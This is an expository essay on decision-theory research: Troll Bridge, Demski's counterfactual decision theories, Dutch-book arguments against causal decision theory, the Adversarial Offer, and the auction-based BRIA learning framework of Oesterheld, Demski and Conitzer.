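Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT, in the broad sense of choosing by counterfactual expectations, whether or not they rest on physical causes. Demski was sceptical for a long time because nobody could say what the correct counterfactuals were. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he describes how he came to see that Eisenstat's view did not require knowing this.

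### Coherence instead of correctness

Demski explains this view by comparing counterfactuals with probabilities. Probability theory requires only that a person's probabilities fit together, so that the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1, and leaves open how likely rain is. The usual defence of such rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* goes through this defence axiom by axiom. For example, if an agent prices a $1 bet on a logical truth at 90 cents, a bookie can buy the bet from the agent and be certain of making 10 cents.

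According to the subjective theory of counterfactuals, a rational agent may likewise hold almost any belief about what an action would lead to, as long as its beliefs obey a few rules of coherence. The theorist's task is then to find the rules. Demski gives the name permissive CDT to a version with very few of them. It has a new kind of sentence, C(A|B), which means that A would be true if B were true. (A and B stand for any two sentences here, so A is not the agent's output.) The sentence obeys one axiom:

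C(A|B) and B → A.

Suppose the agent believes that it would get nothing by taking the $10. If it takes the $10 and gets something, the belief was false. The agent can therefore test a counterfactual belief about an action by taking that action.

Any further axioms must allow a rational agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent always takes the action with the highest counterfactual expectation, without a chicken rule or forced exploration.

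### Shares in what would have happened

To use this theory in a logical inductor, one adds C(A|B) to the language and the axiom to the deductive process. Traders can then buy and sell shares of sentences such as "if the agent took the $10, it would get nothing".

Suppose the agent takes the $10 and gets ten dollars. The axiom refutes the sentence, so the shares become worthless. But the axiom can only refute counterfactuals, so it does not make shares of "if the agent took the $10, it would get ten dollars" worth $1. That requires another rule, for example that exactly one of C(A|B) and C(not A|B) is true. Demski thinks such a rule may be desirable but warns against adding many rules of ordinary logic. If counterfactuals had to respect everything the agent can prove, they could become undefinable for an action it has proved it will not take.

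If the agent takes the $5 instead, the axiom does not apply. Unlike conditional contracts, which the market cancels and refunds when the condition turns out false, the shares about the $10 stay in the market and are worth whatever other traders will pay for them.

It is less clear what the price of such a share should mean. One would like it to be the probability that A would have if B were true. For ordinary conditional probability, a short calculation shows that no sentence can play this role in general. Suppose the sentence "A if B" always had probability P(A|B), even after the agent learned whether A is true. Considering the two cases separately would give

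P(A|B) = P(A if B | A)·P(A) + P(A if B | not A)·P(not A) = 1·P(A) + 0·P(not A) = P(A),

so B could never be evidence about A. Demski had hoped to identify the price of C(A|B) with a counterfactual probability, and he conceded in the comments that this might fail in a similar way.

### Experiments that pay for themselves

Like AIXI, a permissive agent explores only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it gives up to get it. Demski calls this VOI (value of information) exploration.

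In the sequential 5-and-10 problem, suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that taking the $10 always yields ten dollars and a 90% chance that it always yields nothing. Taking the $10 once has an expected payoff of $1, which is $4 less than taking the $5. But if the agent gets ten dollars, it can gain an extra $5 in every later round. With n rounds left, the expected gain from those rounds is 0.1 × 5 × n dollars, which exceeds the $4 loss if n is above 8. If the agent gives the favourable case only a 0.1% chance, it needs almost 1,000 further rounds to justify trying the $10, and if it is certain that the $10 yields nothing, it will never try it.

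The same calculation protects the agent from traps, such as a button that might destroy the world, because the information gained by pressing it would not justify the risk. This caution weakens the guarantee of learning, since an agent that wrongly fears a harmless button will also avoid pressing it.

### A contract the agent buys and sells back

Demski rejects permissive CDT because he thinks a bookie can take money from an agent that follows it. He gave a first version of the argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and a more careful one in 2020. The argument applies to any agent whose counterfactual expectation for some action differs from its conditional expectation.

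In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is perfect, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds either $10 or nothing. An agent gives probability 0.1 to taking one box and holds the contents fixed when it considers its options. Its counterfactual expectations are 10 × 0.1 = $1 for one box and $2 for both. Its conditional expectation for one box is $10, because the predictor is never wrong.

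1. Before the agent decides, he offers it a contract for 20 cents. If the agent takes one box, he will pay it whatever it wins minus $1 (it will owe him $1 if the box is empty). If the agent takes both boxes, the contract is void.
2. The agent is not yet choosing, so it values the contract by its ordinary probabilities. The contract is worth 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 90 cents, and the agent buys it.
3. While the agent is deciding, the bookie offers to buy the contract back for 10 cents. The agent's options now include taking one box and selling, taking one box and keeping the contract, and the same two for both boxes. It evaluates all four by their counterfactual expectations.
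4. If it took one box, it would expect to win $1, so the contract would pay 1 − 1 = 0. If it took both, the contract would be void. Selling adds 10 cents in either case, so the agent sells.

The agent has lost 10 cents whatever it does about the boxes. The same method works for any action a, with a contract on the difference between the agent's actual utility and its counterfactual expectation. Before the decision, the contract is worth

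P(A=a) × (the difference between the two expectations for a),

and during the decision the agent values it at zero. If the conditional expectation is the lower of the two, the bookie reverses the direction of the bet.

*Dutch-Booking CDT* points out that the possible loss shrinks with the probability of the action. If the agent in the example assigned a probability of 0.001 to taking one box, the contract would be worth only about one cent. The agent therefore loses little money even if its two expectations differ widely for a very unlikely action. A logical inductor only has to keep its total losses bounded, so Demski thinks the two expectations will converge only for actions whose probability does not fall too quickly.

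The argument does not show which expectation is wrong. Demski at first thought such arguments favoured EDT, but later concluded only that the two expectations should agree.

### Testing the argument

The bookie needs to know only the agent's two expectations and its probability of taking one box, all of which the agent also knows. He does not know what it will choose, so he is not using inside information. Demski argues that considering an action is not the same as learning that one will take it, so considering a definite action by the time of the second offer does not give the agent good reason to change its mind. Even if the agent did learn something, it should not buy a contract that it will want to sell at a loss whatever it learns.

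The offers must also leave the agent's choice and its probabilities unchanged. A contract that pays when the agent takes one box might lead it to do so. Demski proposes making the contract very small, for example by dividing all its amounts by 1,000, so that it can change the choice only when two actions are almost exactly tied.

The argument's most serious difficulty is that it assumes the action has positive probability. If an agent knows that it will take both boxes, the contract about one box is worth nothing to it, so it has no reason to buy. The argument then requires only that the agent's two expectations agree about taking both boxes, which they do anyway. Demski concedes this but adds that real agents seldom know exactly what they will do, and that a decision theory should also produce good recommendations for agents who don't know.

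But the argument depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose the agent intends to take both boxes, but forced exploration makes it take one box in 1% of rounds. It can sensibly buy the contract as a bet on exploration. If it takes both boxes and sells as intended, it gives up a contract that is void anyway. If exploration makes it take one box, it may still hold the contract and collect $9, so the bookie has no certain profit. Demski replied that CDT still recommends accepting a Dutch book in this case, even if the exploring agent does not accept one. This makes the argument a criticism of CDT as a rule, and a weaker criticism of the exploring programs that logical inductor theorists had been studying.

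Malfunctions raise a similar problem. The agent that takes the $10 only when radiation damages its hardware has a low conditional expectation for the $10 and a high counterfactual expectation. Most people would say it should act on the counterfactual expectation. If radiation makes the agent take the $10, it cannot choose whether to sell a contract, so again the bookie cannot be sure of his profit.

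The argument works best if the agent is uncertain because it has not finished working out its own decision. Demski thinks this is often true of logical inductors, since they do not know their own prices exactly. When the comparison between two actions is close, this uncertainty about prices is enough to leave the choice in doubt.

### A seller who predicts the buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer developed a related argument in which the agent loses money without any contract about its own winnings. In their Adversarial Offer, a buyer may buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The seller predicted his choice the day before and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. He knows that her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys contains $3 with probability 0.25, so his expected loss is $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

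A causal decision theorist nevertheless buys a box. Let p_1, p_2 and p_0 be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1, box 2 or neither, respectively. He believes that box 1 contains money with probability p_0 + p_2, and box 2 with probability p_0 + p_1. These add up to 1 + p_0, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. He therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box. After paying, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

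Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this expected loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to call off the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he treats that purchase like any other event he can forecast. He expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays the 20 cents, even though he could keep his money by refusing both offers.

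Both arguments exploit a difference between how an agent judges its present action and how it judges the same action in advance, but they differ in what the agent may know. Oesterheld and Conitzer insist that the buyer knows all the rules from the start. They considered letting him reverse a purchase for a fee, but he could foresee doing so and decline to buy. Demski's agent can avoid the loss in the same way if it knows that the bookie will offer to buy the contract back, although it then has to turn down a contract that it considers a bargain. Foresight doesn't protect the buyer from the Monday offer, because he pays in advance to escape a choice that he foresees.

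The seller needs to predict the buyer's choice only slightly better than chance, which weakens a possible objection from causal decision theorists that nobody can predict them well enough. If her predictions are right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she predicts the buyer won't choose. The buyer still expects to gain at least 5 cents, but loses an average of 1 − 0.45 × 2.10 = 5.5 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. Choosing by an unpredictable coin toss would help the buyer, but the seller can leave both boxes empty when she sees the buyer toss a coin.

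Requiring a choice to be ratifiable does not help a predictable agent, because none of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. If he is confident that he will buy one of the boxes, the other looks better. If he is confident that he will buy nothing, both boxes look full, so buying either one looks better.

A causal decision theorist can also change his mind in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Before the predictor looks at him, he would pay to commit to taking one box, but afterwards he would take both. His defence is that he could influence the prediction earlier and no longer can. Oesterheld and Conitzer find no such loss of influence between Monday and Tuesday in their example, since the seller has already made her prediction on Sunday.

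They discuss two repairs that keep much of CDT. On Tuesday, the buyer could follow the policy he would have chosen on Monday, which saves the 20 cents but does not help when there is only one decision. He could also use several probability distributions and judge each option by its lowest expected payoff under any of them. He would then decline to buy either box but still take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. A buyer who follows EDT expects to lose 25 cents on either box, so he buys nothing.

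### Newcomb's problem, round after round

A Dutch book is a reason to want counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree, but it does not make an agent learn to match them. Demski tests whether a permissive agent would learn this in repeated rounds of the problem with $1 and $10. Let p again be the probability that the agent takes one box. Two hypotheses compete in the market for counterfactual shares.

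| | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hypothesis | 10p | 1 + 10p |
| Logical hypothesis | 10 | 1 |

Under the physical hypothesis, the opaque box would have the same contents whatever the agent did. Under the logical hypothesis, the prediction would have matched whatever action the agent took. Suppose traders who accept the physical hypothesis start with most of the wealth.

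If the agent predictably takes both boxes, p is near 0 and both hypotheses predict $1. If it plans to take one box as an experiment, the inductor can foresee this, so p is near 1 and both hypotheses predict $10. The agent gets the $10 and still believes it would have got $11 by taking both. A planned experiment therefore cannot distinguish the hypotheses, so the agent has no information to gain from VOI exploration.

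Rounds in which the agent's choice is uncertain look more promising. If p is 0.5, the physical hypothesis gives expectations of $5 for one box and $6 for both, but the agent will actually get $10 for one box or $1 for both. A trader who believes the logical hypothesis can pay $5 for a share in the utility of taking one box and sell a share in the utility of taking both for $6. Suppose the agent then takes one box and gets $10.

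| Utility if the agent took | Price before | Price after | Result for the logical trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $5 | $10 | +$5 |
| Both boxes | $6 | $11 | −$5 |

The axiom rules out every value except $10 for the action that the agent took. The price of the share about taking both boxes also changes. It now reflects the fact that the agent took one box, which implies that the opaque box was full. If the contents would have stayed the same, taking both would have paid $11. The trader sold this share at $6 and now owes $11 on it, so it loses as much as it gained.

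The result is the same if the agent takes both boxes. The trader gains $5 on the share about taking both boxes, but market prices now imply that the opaque box was empty, so the share about taking one box falls from $5 to nothing. Betting on only one of the two shares doesn't help either. The share about taking one box costs 10p dollars and will be worth $10 with probability p and nothing otherwise, so it is a fair bet for anyone who cannot predict the agent's choice.

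The agent can go on believing indefinitely that taking both boxes would have paid $11, a dollar more than taking one, because no observation bears on that belief. It can do so even though it has never received more than $1 for taking both.

Demski did not prove that this happens. A commenter pointed out that traders on the physical side also hold shares in an outcome that will never occur, and could sell them to the other side only at a low price. Who gains would then depend on how the market sets prices between the two. Demski replied that he had tried and failed to show that the physical hypothesis would lose its influence, which is weaker than showing that the hypothesis would keep its influence.

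Eisenstat once defended the agent's belief. Suppose the agent thinks the predictor rewards taking one box only when the agent does so as an experiment. All its observations would fit this theory, and nothing it could do would refute it. Demski agrees that learning is impossible in such a world, but he doesn't think this justifies a learning rule that always favours the physical hypothesis. He also expects a permissive agent to want to rewrite its own code if it may face Newcomb's problem in future.

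### What cancellation would change

With conditional contracts, the logical trader would profit. Suppose it again bets that one box is worth $10 when the price is $5, and that both boxes are worth less than their price of $6. The market cancels the bet about the action the agent doesn't take, and the trader gains $5 on the other bet. It makes this profit in every such round, at the expense of those who believe the physical hypothesis, and prices move towards $10 for one box and $1 for both. The agent then learns to take one box.

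In the 5-and-10 problem, canceling bets instead protected Garrabrant's rich trader from losses, because the agent never took the $10. The logical trader's income also depends on what the agent does, because the trader earns money in rounds where the agent's choice is still open. That income would stop if the agent settled on taking both boxes.

However, ordinary conditional contracts would bring back the Troll Bridge problem, because an agent that uses them has the same conditional expectations as an EDT agent. Demski therefore wanted bets that the market cancels as it does conditional contracts, but that do not respond to proofs in the same way.

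### Agreement without derivation

EDT rests on what Demski calls the inferential theory of counterfactuals, under which an agent should reason about an action as it would about any new information. A Bayesian agent conditions on the action, and a proof-based agent adds it as an axiom. In Troll Bridge, an agent that has a proof that crossing is bad, and then supposes that it crosses, immediately infers the bad result. Almost any version of the inferential theory therefore gets the problem wrong.

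Demski's proposal, restrictive counterfactual decision theory, lies between this theory and permissive CDT. Its rules should be strong enough to make counterfactual and conditional expectations converge as the agent gets good feedback, but they should not force the two to always be equal. In particular, a proof of "B → A" should not imply C(A|B).

To see how this would get an agent across the bridge, suppose its counterfactual and conditional expectations are both +10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Since the two match, a bookie has no difference to exploit. We can now try to repeat the Löbian argument.

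1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10.
2. The conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10.
3. The counterfactual expectation can stay at +10, since no rule ties it to the proof.
4. The agent crosses because crossing looks best. This is not a bad reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent gets +10.

The supposition in step 1 no longer implies that crossing is bad, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Without a proof that crossing is bad, nothing lowers the conditional expectation. The two expectations differ only in a case that never arises, and the agent crosses while assigning probability 1 to everything it has proved.

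This example assumes the right counterfactual expectations. To get them from a market, Demski considered adding further axioms to C(A|B), but he focused more on a new kind of conditional contract. In an ordinary logical inductor, a bet on a safe crossing, given that the agent crosses, combines shares of "the agent crosses safely" with shares of "the agent crosses". If PA proves that crossing causes an explosion, shares of "the agent crosses safely" become worthless at once, and the conditional probability of a safe crossing falls to zero.

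The new contract, an idea Demski admitted "sounds like a huge hack", would be a single unit that traders could not split. Suppose it costs 90 cents, pays $1 if the agent crosses safely and nothing if the bridge explodes, and refunds the 90 cents if the agent stays. A trader who trusts the proof might sell this contract. The trader would break even if the agent stays, lose 10 cents if it crosses safely, and profit only if the bridge actually explodes, so the price should follow what happens when the agent crosses.

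Demski's proposal also goes further than philosophers usually do in rejecting the ratio formula. Philosophers have rejected it as a definition of conditional probability because it is undefined when the condition has probability zero, but as far as Demski knows, they still accept it whenever the denominator is positive. His contracts could depart from it even then. They would probably need a chicken rule, since a contract that the market always cancels gives the agent no usable expectation. Demski does not think adding the rule would revive the Troll Bridge argument, since an agent might cross because of the contract's price rather than the chicken rule.

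### What a learning theorem would need

Demski wants a theorem saying that such an agent comes to know the consequences of its actions. He expects it to need several assumptions:

- There are no traps. In a weak version of the theorem, the environment has none and the inductor is almost certain of this from the start. A strong version would show that belief in traps is the only thing that can stop the agent from exploring enough.
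- The agent gets enough information about its utility, for example as a reward in every round.
- It cares enough about future rounds to pay for experiments now.
- Some trader can predict the environment well enough. This replaces the usual Bayesian assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.
- For permissive CDT, the environment is not Newcomblike, or the agent is confident that it is not. Demski hopes that restrictive counterfactual decision theory could do without this assumption.

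Under these conditions, a lasting disagreement between the two expectations would give a patient agent a reason to experiment. Some trader would bet that the conditional expectation was right, and the agent would find this worth checking. It would then keep taking the action often enough for the disagreement to disappear. This conjecture assumes that the experiment can distinguish between the two expectations, which counterfactual shares failed to do in the Newcomb example.

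Demski sketches a result he thinks is achievable. An agent playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can predict its decisions, but not the outcome of a random device, should learn to let the device choose among the three moves with equal chances. The opponent might lose on purpose for a while to teach the agent a worse habit. But a trader can bet that no option will do better in the long run than the even mixture. If the trader makes money, the agent comes to use the even mixture. If the trader loses money, the opponent has been playing badly, and the agent has done at least as well as the even mixture.

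An agent could also get evidence from a person who comments on actions it has not taken. Eisenstat's theorem about agents that do not want to replace themselves required feedback on counterfactuals, which an agent acting alone does not get but a human supervisor could partly supply. Demski suggests that the supervisor focus on expectations that look very wrong, and the supervisor could also warn the agent about traps. Infra-Bayesian learning, Kosoy's approach with incomplete models, also relies on the value of information instead of forced exploration.

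None of these proposals solves counterfactual mugging or similar problems, because the agents still choose with their current beliefs. The proposals may not fully solve Troll Bridge either. A commenter imagined an agent that derives its counterfactuals from a logical system X, separate from PA, and a troll that blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X is similar enough to PA, the original proof also works inside X, and the agent still refuses to cross. Demski replied that his rules for counterfactuals would be too weak to require such an X, but he called the concern serious. Traders might come to rely on a logic like PA when they price counterfactuals, and an unlucky initial distribution of wealth could then make the agent refuse to cross. His rules would allow a rational agent to cross but would not require it to, and he had no proposal for ruling out agents that refuse.

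Nobody appears to have constructed restrictive counterfactual decision theory yet. Demski wrote in 2021 that he had "not yet concretely constructed any way out", and he presented much of his post as a list of problems ready for others to work on. Readers later asked whether anyone had seriously attempted the mathematics, and nobody in the discussion gave a construction. One reader outlined a theory of logical counterfactuals meant to handle both Troll Bridge and the Dutch book, but it was not fully formal and did not explain how an agent would learn.

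## Learning only from rewards received, 2020 to 2023

Conditional contracts and counterfactual shares both price what an agent would get from an action it rejects. In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer published a theory of choice that has no such prices. In each round t, the agent picks one option from a finite list and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The theory leaves the rewards of the other options undefined. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld compares this setup to choosing one of five boxes every day, and suggests that there may be no fact about what reward the other boxes would have given.

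The theory's test case is the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a reduced version of the problem in which a seller puts money only in the boxes she expects the buyer not to choose. Option a_0 pays 1/2. Option a_1 contains 1 if the agent chooses a_0 and nothing if the agent chooses a_1. Whenever the agent takes the 1/2, it therefore appears to have passed up twice as much, although it would have received nothing by choosing a_1.

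### The trouble with regret

In most theories of repeated choice, that complaint matters. These theories are about multi-armed bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the reward of the one it takes. The learner's regret relative to a fixed strategy is what that strategy would have earned minus what the learner earned. A standard requirement is that the average regret per round goes to zero for every strategy on a given list. To apply this requirement, we need a number for every reward the learner did not receive.

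In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, no deterministic agent can meet the requirement. Suppose it takes a_0 in a fraction f of rounds, so that it earns f/2 per round. If the contents of the boxes had stayed the same, always taking a_1 would have earned f and always taking a_0 would have earned 1/2. The regret relative to the better of these strategies is

max(f, 1/2) − f/2,

which is never below 1/4. It reaches 1/4 when f = 1/2, and the agent then earns only 1/4 per round. By always taking a_0, it would earn twice as much and have twice the regret.

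Bandit theorists avoid this problem by letting the learner randomize in a way the environment cannot predict. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer concede that artificial agents can nearly always do this in practice, since an adversary would need to know their code, exact state and all their random inputs to predict their choices. But they want a theory of rational choice to assume as little as possible about the environment, and they can imagine agents that cannot randomize this way.

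Their other objection applies even when the coins are available. In a version of Newcomb's problem, p is the probability that the agent takes option a_1. Option a_1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and a_2 pays p/4 more than that. An agent that always takes a_1 earns 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4, because a_2 would have paid 1. An agent that always takes a_2 earns only 1/4 but has no regret, because the two options pay the same when p = 0. In general the regret is p²/4, so minimising regret also minimises reward. If a_2 instead pays the same as a_1, every agent has zero regret, whether it earns 1/4 or 3/4.

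A defender of CDT might accept the verdict in the original version, because a_2 has the higher payoff at every p. The variant with equal payoffs is harder to accept, because the best and worst policies have the same regret. Regret compares actions while holding the agent's probabilities fixed, so it does not measure how those probabilities affect the payoffs.

### Promises and tests

The alternative is to judge an agent by whether it takes account of advice that proves reliable. In each round t, the agent chooses an option and states an estimate e_t of the reward it will receive. A hypothesis h is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward h_t for taking it. Estimates and promises lie between 0 and 1.

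An agent does not overestimate if the average of its errors,

(1/T) · Σ_{t≤T} (e_t − r_t),

is at most zero in the limit. It may overestimate in particular rounds, even infinitely many, as long as the average excess disappears.

A hypothesis outpromises the agent in round t if h_t is greater than e_t. The agent has then settled for less than the hypothesis offered, and it needs a reason. The reason must come from a test set M, a set of rounds in which the agent took the option that h recommended. The record of h before round T is

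Σ_{t∈M, t<T} (r_t − h_t),

the total by which the rewards in those rounds exceeded or fell short of the promises. The agent covers h if one of two things is true:

- h outpromises the agent only finitely many times.
- For some test set, the record of h goes to minus infinity over the rounds in which h outpromises the agent.

A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, for a class of hypotheses is an agent that does not overestimate and that covers every hypothesis in the class. Both conditions are needed because an agent could trivially meet either one alone. It could avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, and it could cover every hypothesis, whatever it chose, by always estimating 1, since no hypothesis could then outpromise it.

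The criterion determines how a BRIA behaves in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The hypothesis "take a_0, which pays 1/2" predicts the reward exactly, so its record is zero on any test set. A BRIA that covers it can therefore estimate less than 1/2 only finitely often. Since the BRIA does not overestimate, its average reward must reach 1/2, which requires the fraction of rounds in which it takes a_0 to approach 1. This argument does not depend on what a_1 contained when the agent took a_0.

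### The auction

One can build a BRIA by holding an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a position i on a numbered list and a wealth that starts at zero. Round t goes as follows.

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and adopts that bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward r_t.
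4. Every hypothesis, including the winner, receives an allowance of t^(−1) · i^(−2).

Suppose that hypothesis 1 recommends a_1 and promises 1, while hypothesis 2 recommends a_0 and promises 1/2. The misleading hypothesis has the better position, with an allowance of 1/t against 1/(4t). If it also wins the tie in round 1, the auction runs like this, with figures rounded to two decimals:

| Round | Bid for a_1 | Bid for a_0 | Choice | Reward | Wealth after, for a_1 | Wealth after, for a_0 |
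|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | a_1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | a_1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | a_1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.46 | a_0 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.50 | a_1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.50 | a_0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.50 | a_0 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.50 | a_1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Each time hypothesis 1 wins, it loses everything it has bid and must save up its allowance until it can bid more than 1/2 again. This takes longer each time because the allowance shrinks. Hypothesis 1 next wins in rounds 13, 22 and 36, and it wins only 14 of the first 1,000 rounds. The agent's average reward over the 1,000 rounds is 0.493.

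The allowance must meet two conflicting requirements. One is that each hypothesis must receive an infinite total, because otherwise a good one could go broke through early bad luck and never get another chance. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is infinite, even after multiplication by i^(−2). If a hypothesis still outpromises the agent infinitely often, its wealth must be below its promise each time, or it would have won the auction. It has then lost nearly all of an allowance that grows without limit, so its record goes to minus infinity, as coverage requires.

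But the allowance paid out per round must go to zero, because it finances all the overestimation. A hypothesis can overpay only with money it has received as allowance or earned by beating its earlier bids. The sum of i^(−2) over all hypotheses is about 1.64, so the allowances of the first 1,000 rounds total about 12.3. The agent's average overestimate over those rounds is therefore at most 0.0123.

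In the 5-and-10 problem, with rewards divided by ten, the hypothesis "take the $10, which pays 1" wins auctions, and the agent receives the promised reward. Garrabrant's rich trader has no counterpart here. A rich hypothesis that promises very little for the $10 loses the auction to the accurate one. If it instead promises 1 for the $5, it loses half of its bid whenever it wins. Low promises for an option do no harm as long as some hypothesis makes a high one, and the agent soon finds out whether the high promise is accurate.

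### Why the hypotheses make promises

A simpler design would follow whichever recommendations had brought the highest rewards. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer show that this can fail when the problems vary. Suppose an agent must pick a number from a list and receives that number as its reward. One policy picks the largest number. Another picks the smallest number above 1/2, if there is one, and the largest otherwise. If the agent happens to try the first policy on the list {0.3, 0.4} and the second on {0.6, 0.9}, it gets 0.4 and 0.6 and wrongly concludes that the second policy is better.

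Using promises corrects for the difficulty of each problem. The better policy can promise 0.4 on one list and 0.9 on the other, and keep both promises. The other policy can keep a promise of only 0.6 on {0.6, 0.9}, so it loses the auction there. Random testing, as in a medical trial, would also remove the bias, but it would again require unpredictable coins.

A hypothesis can also specialise by promising 0 in most rounds and bidding only on a rare kind of problem that it handles well, much as a trader in a logical inductor can choose to bet on only certain sentences. AXRP contrasts this with regret minimisation, in which a learner generally finds out only which adviser is best overall.

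### What a BRIA can achieve

The auction takes little computation. If every hypothesis needs on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs on the order of g(t)·q(t) steps, where q can grow arbitrarily slowly. The agent can delay each hypothesis's first payment so that only finitely many have money to bid in any round, and then it only has to find the highest bid. A logical inductor must search for prices that balance all its traders' orders, which takes far longer.

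The extra factor q is unavoidable if the class contains every hypothesis computable within the bound g. Suppose the agent met that bound. Then some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. This would exceed the agent's estimate whenever the estimate was below 1, but the agent would never take the recommended option in those rounds and so could never test the hypothesis. A BRIA must therefore compute for slightly longer than the hypotheses it covers. As a result, no hypothesis can always work out what the agent will do, which limits the self-knowledge that caused problems for the earlier agents.

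A second result concerns guaranteed payoffs. Suppose that an efficient program can find, in each round, an option a_t and a number L_t such that the agent receives at least L_t if it takes a_t. Then the agent's average reward is, in the limit, at least the average of the L_t. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends a_t and promises L_t. This hypothesis's record never becomes negative, so its promise exceeds the agent's estimate only finitely often. The agent's estimate is therefore at least L_t from some round onwards, and the agent's rewards match its estimates on average. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer interpret this result as protection against being drained of money, because an agent that can walk away with a guaranteed sum will not, on average, end up with less.

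The guarantee extends to gambles on computations. Suppose one option pays 1 if a very distant digit of π is even and another pays 0.4. The gamble pays nothing in about half of the rounds, so no hypothesis can guarantee 1/2 every time. But a hypothesis that recommends the gamble and promises 0.49 gains about 0.01 per test on average, as long as the agent cannot pick out rounds in which the digit tends to be odd. Its record becomes and stays positive, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it. The same is true for any promise below 1/2, so the agent earns at least 1/2 on average.

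The digits must look random to any selection rule as powerful as the agent, not only to the hypotheses, because the agent decides when to run the tests. If the payoffs are truly random, the result holds with probability 1.

### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma

If Newcomb's predictor is always right, taking one box guarantees $1,000,000. By the theorem on guaranteed payoffs, a BRIA must average at least that much, so it takes one box in nearly every round. A hypothesis that recommends taking both boxes and predicts a reward of $1,001,000 occasionally wins the auction, but the opaque box is then empty and the hypothesis loses almost its whole bid.

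The same theorem supports taking both boxes against a weaker predictor. Suppose she puts $1,000,000·p_t in the opaque box, where p_t is a probability that some hypothesis can compute before the agent chooses. Taking both boxes guarantees $1,000,000·p_t + $1,000, and taking one always yields $1,000 less. A BRIA must average at least the larger amount, which it can do only by taking both boxes in nearly every round. A BRIA's choice therefore depends on whether the predictor can foresee its tests, just as LIEDT's choice depends on whether she can foresee exploration. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer say that BRIAs generally choose as EDT does in the simple cases that philosophers discuss, where the predictor can usually foresee the tests.

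Two identical BRIAs learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. With the earlier payoffs, a hypothesis might recommend defection and promise 3, the reward for defecting alone. But whenever this hypothesis wins the auction in one agent, its copy wins the auction in the other, so both agents defect and the hypothesis receives 1. The hypothesis that recommends cooperation and promises 2 does receive 2, because both agents cooperate when it wins. An agent that minimises regret defects here because it holds the other player's choice fixed.

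Cooperation breaks down if a hypothesis can defect in rounds when its counterpart does not. On AXRP, Oesterheld gives the example of hypotheses that decide by looking at a pixel in a picture of a wall, where the pixel could differ between the two agents. In his experiments, the agents generally learned to defect, though the hypotheses were simple and did not try to coordinate. He did not know whether cooperation would arise without fine-tuning the two auctions to be copies.

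The general theorem about games permits both outcomes and many others. A player's maximin payoff is the most she can guarantee with a single action, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma because defecting never yields less. If a pattern of joint play gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, then for any classes of hypotheses there are two BRIAs whose play converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, every BRIA that covers at least the simplest constant hypotheses gets its maximin payoff or more on average.

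The proof that cooperation can be sustained uses two agents designed for each other. Each always estimates its reward at, say, 1.5. In 90% of rounds both cooperate, and in the remaining 10% they take turns testing every hypothesis that promises more than 1.5. During a test, the other player makes whatever move is worst for the action being tested, so defection earns 1 and cooperation earns 0. Both rewards fall short of what was promised, although a promise of 2 for cooperating would have been accurate in 90% of rounds. The agents average at least 1.8, so their estimate of 1.5 is not too high.

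This proof exposes a weakness in the criterion, which sets how often an agent must test a hypothesis but does not require the tests to be representative. The same method can sustain a pattern in which both players cooperate 55% of the time and player 1 defects alone in the other 45%. Player 1 then averages 2.45 and player 2 only 1.1, yet both satisfy the criterion. A BRIA considers only the reward of the current round, so the agents do not accept this out of fear of later punishment, as players in ordinary repeated games might.

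### The price of testing

An unproven trader in a logical inductor can make tiny bets that barely affect the prices. A BRIA cannot take an action in tiny amounts, so to test a hypothesis it has to do what the hypothesis recommends. It must keep testing even hypotheses with terrible records, in case they were only unlucky. If one of them recommends a trap, the agent will eventually fall into it, as it would with ε-exploration.

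All the results hold only in the limit. How soon a BRIA chooses well depends on when the right hypothesis first has enough money to win, and on how much money goes to bad ones. Larger allowances help the agent discover good hypotheses sooner, but they also give bad hypotheses more money to bid with afterwards. An agent asked every day to price a bet on a fair coin would never stop giving absurd answers entirely, though it would give them in a shrinking fraction of rounds.

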